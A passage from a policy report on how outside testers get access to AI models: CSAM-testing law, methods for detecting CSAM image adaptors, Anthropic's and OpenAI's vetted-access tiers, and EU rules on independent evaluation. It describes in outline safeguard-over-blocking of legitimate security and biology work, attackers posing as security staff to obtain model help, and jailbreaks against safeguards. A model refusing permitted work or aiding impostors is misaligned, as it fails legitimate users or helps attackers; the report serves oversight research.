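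The bill gives auditors no immunity, and it says that complying with its requirements is not a defence to any civil or criminal action. That provision prevents a company from using a clean audit to escape a lawsuit, but it does not protect an auditor who generates an illegal image while following the Commission's standards. The Commission could avoid this problem by telling auditors to use lawful substitutes, but the audit would then miss what developers already find hardest to measure.

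Pfefferkorn's idea of limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors might not help auditors under the bill, which bars anyone who has received money from any chatbot provider in the previous three years. That independence makes them harder to classify as a company's contractors.

### Testing a model without making an image

Another approach is to look for signs of danger inside a model. Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to do this for LoRA adaptors. These are small files that people attach to an image model to specialise it, for example in watercolours or a particular person's face. Offenders make and trade adaptors that specialise a model in CSAM.

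An image model of this kind starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps. The researchers attach an adaptor to the model and feed the model noise without a prompt. At each step, they record the activity in certain layers of the network, but they never turn the result into a picture. They then average the readings across all steps and noise samples. With 512 samples and 30 steps, there are 15,360 readings for each layer. The average is a fingerprint of how the adaptor has changed the model. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, then sorts the fingerprints into ordinary content, adult sexual content and CSAM. The researchers call the method Gaussian probing, after the type of noise it uses.

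They first tried it on about 2,000 adaptors that they had trained themselves on ordinary or adult images. They then tested it on adaptors from CivitAI and on real CSAM adaptors for three image models. The classifier caught every CSAM adaptor:

| Image model | CSAM adaptors tested | Missed | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | Under 1% |
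| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4.21% |

It also flagged 1.9% of the adult adaptors for FLUX.1-dev as CSAM. Nobody knows exactly what the adaptors' makers trained them on, so some of those flags may have been correct.

The press release, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes the method as 100% accurate at identifying CSAM adaptors. The method did identify every CSAM adaptor in the study, but the samples were small. A method that missed 15% of CSAM adaptors would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 18 in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 sample. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the categories can be told apart, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

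False alarms matter more as the number of files grows. With an error rate of 4.21%, a site that screened 100,000 ordinary adaptors for FLUX.1-dev would wrongly flag about 4,200. Staff could not check a flagged file by running it to see what it makes. They could remove all the flagged files, which would be unfair to some creators, or pass them to someone with legal authority to investigate further. The researchers warn that automated filtering without clear policies and human oversight could become censorship.

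The method worked about as well after the researchers disguised a set of adult adaptors in one simple way, but they did not test many other ways of evading it. They also looked only for adaptors trained directly on harmful material. The study does not cover merged models, the underlying image models or harmless adaptors that become dangerous when combined.

### Doing without illegal files altogether

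Gaussian probing still relied on organisations with legal authority to hold the CSAM adaptors, which the researchers never possessed. They used only four noise samples for FLUX.1-dev instead of 512, for security reasons and because the model is so large. They also avoided a related technique that searches for the most revealing inputs, because it might produce CSAM by accident and a court might treat the search as intent to generate it.

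A second method avoids the illegal files completely. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, by Africa, Heine and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), describes a classifier trained on the main direction in which an adaptor changes each relevant layer of an image model. This method does not require running the model. Because the researchers could not study CSAM, they used the apparent age of people in synthetic portraits as a harmless substitute.

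On 300 adaptors trained on faces, the classifier separated children, young people and adults with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. It did not confidently assign an age group to any of the 627 adaptors that had nothing to do with age.

These are strong results for a screening tool that needs no illegal material, but they show only that the method can recognise an adaptor trained on children's faces. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that success on these harmless substitutes does not guarantee success on CSAM. Someone with permission to hold adaptors trained on CSAM would have to test the method on them.

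### What still needs an exemption

Both methods reduce the need for an exemption but do not remove it. They are most useful to sites that host adaptors, because these sites can now screen uploads without generating anything. Such sites have little reason to seek permission to make illegal images, though they may still need a lawful way to deal with the files they flag.

A company that builds a general-purpose image model has not deliberately trained it on CSAM, so there may be no specialised adaptor to detect. The danger is that a user will find a request that gets past the safeguards, and the model will combine things it learned separately to produce CSAM. Those safeguards often include filters on prompts and finished pictures, which neither method examines. Suriyakumar and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether their approach could assess a model that nobody has specialised.

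If that work succeeds, a developer could check most versions of a model by examining its internals and generate images only when the result was unclear. This would create fewer illegal images and cause reviewers less distress. But the developer would still need permission to generate those images, and researchers would need to generate some to find out whether the internal checks were right.

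## How do companies vet people for access to less restricted models?

Unlike asking a model for CSAM, asking for help with hacking or biology is not usually a crime in itself, so developers have more freedom to decide who may do it. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer vetted access, in which they check applicants before giving them access to a model or to a version with fewer safeguards. Their main programmes are for people who want to use a model to defend computers or study disease. Someone who wants to test the model itself usually needs a different permission.

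### Why safeguards stop the wrong people

A security engineer at a hospital may ask a model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, to confirm that a flaw in the hospital's systems is dangerous. A criminal who wants to break into those systems may ask for the same program. Developers screen such requests with classifiers, which have the text of the request but little information about the sender. A classifier strict enough to stop the criminal will therefore often stop the engineer too.

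In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explained that the company had chosen "a wider safety margin" because the model had become better at hacking, so its classifiers would continue to block some harmless work. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that Fable models would also continue to refuse professional questions about biology and drug development, which left researchers in those fields with the company's less capable Opus models. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers had already objected when the first Fable model came out and they learned that it would pass such questions to an older model.

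Safeguards also hide what a model can do without them. If Fable refuses to write an exploit, a tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not how good the exploit would have been. That matters because safeguards sometimes fail, and someone who stole the model could remove them.

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards on Mythos. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For two cybersecurity tests, the company reports a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. An outside evaluator with an ordinary Fable account would struggle to check those figures.

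### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anyone can use Fable. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that both versions cost the same. Approved customers therefore get a model that refuses less often but is no more capable or cheaper.

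In April 2026, Anthropic announced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and offered it for defensive work to a much smaller group, the roughly 50 participants in Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) describes the June expansion, which added power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

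Later that month, the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify identities, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The government later lifted the restrictions. Identity checks can therefore help a company comply with export rules as well as prevent misuse.

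In October, Anthropic divided its cybersecurity programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on computer systems, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
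| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier includes Mythos. Only about 50 participants had access to the model in the spring, but an independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for a newer version, with tighter safeguards than a professional red team would get. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards would still apply if a security researcher asked Mythos about dangerous pathogens.

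The programme for life scientists is newer. In August, Anthropic was still setting it up with the US government and had just begun enrolling participants.

### What applicants have to prove

For Defense Access, individuals need to provide a government photo ID and describe their security work, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and declare that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, organisations will need stronger authentication and must stop using long-lived keys.

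Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant attacks computer systems professionally and with permission. An established testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as full membership of FIRST, an international body for security response teams, or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one must show all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old;
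- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with recognised certificates;
- a redacted contract or report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

A company's own red team must name its leader, give its approximate size and supply proof of the company's wider security programme. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Every organisation in this tier must run background checks on its users.

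Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they can lawfully test critical systems and explain what work they cannot do with Red Team Access.

Some organisations may be refused access however good their paperwork is. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusal that included an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. A careful researcher could therefore be refused because of the country they work in. The company also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

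### What users may do, and who is watching

By default, approval covers work on the user's own code, products and systems, and independent bug bounty research that follows the bounty's rules. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients. Under the simplest arrangement, the firm's own staff must operate the model and give clients only finished results, such as a report. A firm that serves clients without this approval can be removed from the programme.

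Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, extortion and election interference. Its ordinary Usage Policy still applies in full.

Mythos users normally have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and staff can review the flags. Customers who are already exempt from data retention can stay exempt. Anthropic also plans a system that would run the automated checks on data stored in a customer's own infrastructure.

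This monitoring is a reasonable condition for a hospital that wants help with its defences. It is harder for an independent evaluator to accept, because the developer could read the test questions. The developer might then fix only the failures that the evaluator was looking for, and later scores would make the model appear safer than it was.

Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, but the published rules include no independent appeal. Longpre and colleagues objected to similar wording in the company's safe harbour, and their objection is at least as strong here because a red team could lose access mid-project.

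### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's programme also uses tiers. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, and OpenAI later added models it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI's reasoning is that access should depend on who is using a model, how they are using it and what evidence there is that they can be trusted.

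The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, have a paid account and verify their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device that makes it much harder for someone else to take over their account. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to get one or lose access.

Individuals can apply only for OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and these organisations need further approval to use its most capable specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI does not relax the safeguards on its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue users. An independent researcher therefore gets less access from OpenAI than from Anthropic, whose lowest tier includes its newest Mythos model.

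Both companies restrict work for outside customers, and neither exempts users from data retention just because it has approved them. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves the company plenty of room for judgement. Paying for a contract does not guarantee admission.

OpenAI's biology scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is much more exclusive. It is for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company, and they request an application from their account representative. OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and intended work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on subjects that could be useful for both medicine and weapons, but the model still blocks help with weaponisation.

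Google was one of the first participants in Project Glasswing, so it has used another company's restricted model. It is less clear whether Google offers outsiders a comparable programme for its own models.

### Using a model and testing one

The name Red Team Access can mislead readers interested in AI safety, because "red teaming" here has its older meaning of attacking computer systems. The user attacks, for example, a bank's network with the model's help, rather than attacking the model itself.

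Neither Anthropic's cybersecurity programme nor OpenAI's mentions testing the model itself. Daybreak users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI owns the model. A Daybreak user would therefore probably need separate permission to try to defeat the model's remaining safeguards.

| Scheme | What it provides | Does it permit attacks on the model's safeguards? |
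|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Mythos and other models for security work | Not mentioned; the Usage Policy applies |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Fewer refusals for security work | Not mentioned; users may test only systems they are authorised to test |
| OpenAI's life science programme | More detailed answers for biology research | Not mentioned; usage policies apply |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | Credits for standard models | Not its purpose |
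| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Credits for safety research | No exemption from the Usage Policy |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Free access to a model for attempts to break its safeguards | Yes, for accepted applicants |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Rewards for jailbreaks on one subject | Yes, for accepted applicants |

The boundary is less clear for tests of what a model can do. Suppose a firm with Red Team Access runs Mythos on a practice network to find out how much of an attack it can complete alone. The tier allows this because the firm is writing exploits with permission on its own systems, and the test also measures a dangerous capability. A vetted user can probably do some useful evaluation this way. But the same approval would not let the firm test whether Mythos helps with biological weapons, or whether an impostor could get it to carry out a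 banned attack.

A university AI safety group might not qualify for Red Team Access. Universities can apply to Anthropic's programme, but the evidence requirements for Red Team Access are designed for security firms, government red teams and companies' own red teams. A group that studies language models may have no clients or certified penetration testers.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* named "safety testers" among the groups the company would prioritise in future. By December, Anthropic's published tiers still had no category for them.

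Schemes that support researchers mostly provide money or credits. Anthropic's AI for Science offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but Anthropic says it gives no access to non-public models. The credits help a biologist who needs computing power, but not an evaluator who needs to see what a model does with fewer safeguards.

Selective bug bounties permit attacks on the model, and in that respect they offer safety testers more than the larger programmes do. But the company chooses the subject and defines success, so a tester who wanted to know whether the model manipulates lonely users would have no reason to enter. The non-disclosure agreements may also stop participants from publishing what they find.

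A developer can also arrange an outside evaluation directly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic reports that METR's findings agreed with its own view that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research. Such arrangements can allow deeper testing than a bounty, but only a few organisations get them.

### Why saying "I'm a tester" is not enough

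In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers posed as legitimate security staff to get its model's help. Anyone can claim to be security staff, and the conversation alone provides no reliable way to check. If developers set their models to accept such claims, the safeguards would mainly stop people who are unwilling to lie.

Vetting relies on evidence from outside the conversation. A passport connects the account to a person whom the police can find, and a public register connects it to a business. If done accurately, these checks should stop casual impostors and make others easier to trace. They are less effective against a government's spies, who may have real documents and could set up a company a year in advance. Both companies also insist on strong login security because criminals could hijack an approved user's account. Monitoring addresses misuse by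 genuine employees of approved firms.

A company can lower the risk by sharing a model's results instead of access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access is the greatest danger, because a user can keep trying to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic therefore gives some defenders only specific results, such as a security alert or a software patch. This suits a hospital that just wants its software fixed, but it doesn't help someone testing the model, who has to choose the prompts and see the raw answers.

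Techzine notes that Anthropic may store a scan of an applicant's ID, a photo or video, and measurements of their face. Such identity checks may deter honest researchers who publish under a pseudonym or fear their own government. People who test without applying have to rely on whatever general promise the company makes to outsiders.

### Who gets chosen

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. The first Glasswing participants were mostly large organisations, and Anthropic initially required them to keep their discoveries confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that critics said this could leave smaller organisations exposed to attacks. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity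 findings with others* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company began telling participants they could generally reveal their involvement and share findings, tools and code. Anthropic still sets the rules, but public criticism appears to have influenced them.

The companies' main reply is that access is widening. Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", and it now accepts individuals and has a route for small firms. When OpenAI expanded its programme, it planned to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. But neither company's programme pages give the number of people admitted or refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether a little-known applicant has much of a chance.

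Some of the rules favour established organisations. Glasswing members move into Anthropic's highest tier without a new review for current models, while newcomers wait for a joint review by Anthropic and the US government. OpenAI's biology scheme excludes any institution that is not already a customer. Requiring an existing agreement seems hard to justify on safety grounds alone. A contract gives OpenAI a known organisation to hold responsible, but OpenAI could sign one with a university after checking its laboratory.

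A company's choice of participants matters more when they are evaluating its model than when they are using it to secure their own systems. Anthropic has little reason to prefer a friendly water company to a critical one if the water company is only using Mythos to find holes in its own network. But an evaluator who reports on Mythos is judging Anthropic, and may hope to be invited back. Even if that evaluator is honest, readers can't tell which other evaluators Anthropic turned down.

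Companies can reasonably insist on knowing who uses a model that can attack power grids, but they do not also need to decide whose research is worth doing. Anthropic already accepts outside bodies' judgement of security firms, since membership of FIRST or an industry accreditation can replace much other evidence. An equivalent credential for AI evaluators would let a developer check an applicant's identity and security while someone else judged the research, but Anthropic's published rules do not list one.

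## What must developers in the European Union allow outside testers to do?

The European Commission and the experts it appoints are the only outside testers that the EU's AI Act clearly obliges developers of the most powerful AI models to admit. Companies that have signed a voluntary Code of Practice have also promised to give some independent evaluators free access, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who follow five rules.

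### The Act and the Code

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities rival those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the developer can contest this.

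Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require outsiders to do the testing, so a company could in principle rely on its own staff.

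The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Its Safety and Security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), calls for independent evaluators before and after a model's release. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, though under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not simply for breaking a promise in the Code. A signatory that ignored its promises would still take a risk, because it would need another way to show that it had met its legal duties.

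### Access before and after release

The Code's terms differ between the two stages:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own team | An "adequate number" of independent evaluators |
| Versions of the model | Where appropriate, the one with the fewest safeguards | The most capable version on the market, and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards |
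| Other information | Where appropriate, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, relevant training data and past test results | The model's written reasoning, if available |
| Time and resources | Enough time (at least 20 business days for most tests), computing power and engineering support | Free access, with no minimum period |
| Company's use of test data | May store or analyse it only with the evaluators' express permission | May use results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may train on test data only with express permission |

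One danger in the vetted access programmes is that a developer will fix only the failures an evaluator was looking for. The limits on test data make this harder before release. The danger remains after release because a signatory may still study the results to reduce risk, as long as it does not train the model on the test data without permission.

A company can skip outside evaluation, at either stage, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. This is a sensible exception for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing product. But outsiders may never have tested the earlier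 model, because it can qualify as the reference if it was on sale before the Code came out, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

A company can also do without outside evaluators before release if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the exception to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. These requirements should discourage token searches, although a company could still deter good candidates by offering poor terms.

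Companies also choose the evaluators. For access after release, they must publish the criteria they use to assess applications. For testing before release, they must explain their choice to the AI Office and give it any available reports from the evaluators. The evaluators keep control over whether their findings are published. The Code defines independent evaluators as those that do not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management. This leaves some doubt about whether an evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer's contracts counts as independent.

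### Five rules for protection from retaliation

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators because of their testing or because they publish their findings. The evaluators keep this protection as long as they:

1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability through their testing, unless they have express permission;
2. do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and, if they do access such data, collect only what they need, do not pass it on and erase it as soon as the law allows;
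3. do not deliberately use their access to do anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security;
4. do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the model's supply chain, although disclosure under policies and timelines agreed beforehand does not count as a threat;
5. follow the company's public procedure for responsible disclosure, which must prevent the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

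This combines a legal safe harbour with a technical one, since suspending an evaluator's account would presumably count as technical retaliation. It is also stricter about publication than companies' voluntary promises elsewhere. Thirty business days is about six weeks, roughly half the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues suggested. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its bug bounty rules of May 2026 set no deadline for approving publication, so it would need a faster procedure for evaluators who test under the Code.

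xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to an extract from the Commission's website reproduced by AI for Less Suffering. Its February 2026 security notice contains no promise not to sue people who test its products, but the chapter commits it to such a promise for independent evaluators.

The promise probably does not protect everyone who tests a model. It appears in the part of the Code about monitoring after release, directly after the rules on selecting evaluators, so a company could argue that it covers only those it has selected. Someone who tested the model through an ordinary account could reply that they met the Code's definition of "independent external", which does not mention selection. That argument seems weaker, because the promise refers to "the" evaluators, which suggests the ones selected under the preceding rules. It is also unclear whether evaluators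 who test before release have the same protection, although they would normally have a contract.

The Code also does not say who decides whether an evaluator has broken a rule. The third rule could cause the most trouble, because a company might claim that getting a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus was itself a risk to the public. An evaluator who kept the answer secure would have a good argument against this claim, but the Code provides no appeal. Evaluators are not parties to the Code, so they probably could not sue a company for breaking it. Their best option would be to complain to the AI Office.

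### The Commission's own power to test

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission access to models whether or not a company has promised it. The European Commission's *Article 92* reproduces the text as amended to July 2026. If the documents it has requested are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

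The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission's request for access to specify the technical means, conditions and deadline. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the Commission does. This protects the tests better than the Code does, because the Commission can test the model without the developer learning what it tried.

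The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Those contracts do not automatically rule an expert out. A strict ban could have excluded many of the most experienced testers of advanced models, who gained that experience by working with developers.

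The rules for the scientific panel are stricter. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their two-year terms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

A developer can object that an expert lacks independence or expertise, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the developer proves this "manifestly and unequivocally". It may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change or who fails to protect confidential information.

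According to Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, but it may have started one privately, since the article does not require an announcement. The AI Office can also begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, asking a developer about internal tests and safeguards before requesting access. A few months without a public case is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to use the power.

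Article 92 is of limited use to researchers who want to study their own questions. They can answer a call for experts, but the Commission decides which model to examine and why. The experts must also keep business secrets confidential, so they may be less free to publish than evaluators working under the Code.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change Article 92. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), the amendments extended the rules on testing AI systems in real-world conditions and gave member states until August 2027 to provide regulatory sandboxes. These are supervised programmes in which a developer tests a new system under a plan agreed with a regulator. The amendments also allow the AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU.

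Sandboxes include their own safe harbour. A developer that keeps to its plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines under the AI Act, although it remains liable for any damage it causes. This protects companies testing their own products but does not give outsiders the right to test them.

The Act also excludes some research, including testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It separately excludes systems developed solely for scientific research. According to the blog, a commercial system does not qualify for this second exclusion just because it is used in a research project. Researchers whose work falls outside the Act are still bound by criminal law and the developer's terms of service.

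The amendments also banned nudification apps and the creation of CSAM with AI systems, according to a statement by the lawmaker Michael McNamara in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, gives developers another reason to check whether their safeguards work, but it provides no defence if a test produces an illegal image.

### How researchers get data from social media platforms

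Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already lets national regulators, rather than companies, decide which researchers may study the internal data of very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40, which sets out this power, is the most developed example of delegated permission in European technology law.

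Suppose a sociologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether TikTok recommends videos about self-harm to teenagers. She can apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator responsible for the DSA, in the country where TikTok has its EU base. That is Ireland, as it is for many of the largest platforms. She can also apply through the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment, but the Irish one decides.

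A researcher who wants data from TikTok must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding. She must also show that she can protect the data and that she needs it to study systemic risks in the EU or how well the platform is reducing them. She must commit to publishing her results free of charge. If she meets these conditions, the regulator makes her a "vetted researcher" and sends TikTok a formal request for the data.

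TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.

This route opened on 29 October 2025, so it has had little time to produce research. The regulator can take up to 80 working days to decide on an application, and an objection from the platform can add to that. A separate rule in Article 40 gives researchers access to public data. It has been in use for longer and has met resistance. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. The Commission can punish companies that don't cooperate, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing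 researchers.

Much of the Article 40 approach could work for AI models. The AI Office or a national regulator could check evaluators against published conditions and then order a developer to admit them. The developer could raise specific security concerns but could not choose the evaluators. Vetting need not give the regulator control of the research, since researchers vetted under Article 40 still choose their questions and publish their findings.

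The security objection would be harder to handle. A platform can often reduce the danger by removing names from a dataset or letting researchers analyse it in a secure facility. An evaluator of an AI model may need a version with few safeguards, which is itself dangerous to share. A developer could therefore object to almost every serious request, and the regulator would need enough expertise to tell a real risk from an excuse.

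A four-month wait would also be a problem because a developer may have replaced its model by then, whereas old social media posts would still be useful. A regulator could deal with this by approving evaluators in advance for a whole class of models. It would also need to decide whether to keep the requirement that researchers belong to an institution, because that requirement would exclude many independent testers.

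Article 40 gives researchers access to records but doesn't protect them if they make a system misbehave. A vetted researcher might be able to ask X how often its chatbot Grok had posted sexualised images, but Article 40 would not authorise them to try to make Grok produce more. A version of Article 40 for AI models would need to add protection from retaliation, as the Code does, and deal separately with criminal law.

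### Companies that have not signed

The Code binds only developers that have accepted it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and no Chinese developer was among the original signatories. If these companies have models on the EU market that carry systemic risk, they must still meet the Act's testing duties, and the Commission can still use Article 92. But they have not promised under the Code to give independent evaluators access or to refrain from retaliation.

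The gap matters most for a model available only through the company's service, because even an evaluator with good reasons for testing would depend on the company's ordinary terms.

The Code may still influence companies that have not signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter could shape what is expected of advanced AI developers worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already lists the Code's rules on outside evaluators alongside eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Public comparisons like this may embarrass a company that falls short, but they would not help a researcher whose account the company had closed.

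### Can testers generate illegal images?

Neither the Code nor Article 92 gives a tester a defence for generating CSAM. Whether one exists depends on each member state's criminal law, which must meet minimum standards set by a 2011 EU directive. The EU is now replacing that directive. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that negotiators from the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026. BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, an automated legislation tracker, reports that a parliamentary committee approved the deal on 4 November but that it still awaited formal adoption.

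The recast EU directive will make some tests legally riskier. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026), the directive requires every member state to criminalise possessing AI-generated CSAM, as well as designing, adapting or supplying AI systems built specifically to make it. The second offence should not cover an ordinary image generator, but it might cover a researcher who modified one to see how easily it could become an abuse tool.

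Member states may be able to create an exception. The 2011 directive punishes conduct only if it is "without right", and explains that this phrase allows a state to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. The Council of the European Union's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2024), the member states' negotiating position for the new directive, kept that explanation and added work by organisations that act in the public interest against child sexual abuse. Each state would decide which organisations to authorise, and whether to cover all their staff or only selected people.

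That resembles the British scheme, but the public-interest work that the Council described mainly involves receiving reports of abuse material, analysing it and getting it removed, rather than generating new images to test a model. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* reports that the June deal contains a clear exemption for hotlines, but neither that report nor the Internet Watch Foundation mentions one for AI testing.

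The revised directive therefore seems to let states authorise testing, but it does not authorise anyone itself. A government that wanted to protect testers would have to write a defence into its own law, probably based on the work's scientific purpose. An AI company might find it harder to qualify than a university or a child protection charity, because testing a product before launch looks less like science. A defence in one country might also not protect a colleague who received the images in another.

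This could put companies that sign the Code in a difficult position. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CSAM is not one of them, but Samwald and colleagues include it among the examples that companies must consider when they list a model's possible systemic risks. If a company decides that CSAM is a systemic risk of its model, the Code expects the company's testers to be as skilled as the people who would misuse the model. In a country without a legal defence for this testing, they could not lawfully do everything an offender would. The Code accepts substitute tests for classified material, and a company could make a good case for using lawful substitutes here too.

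## What can government testers do that private testers cannot?

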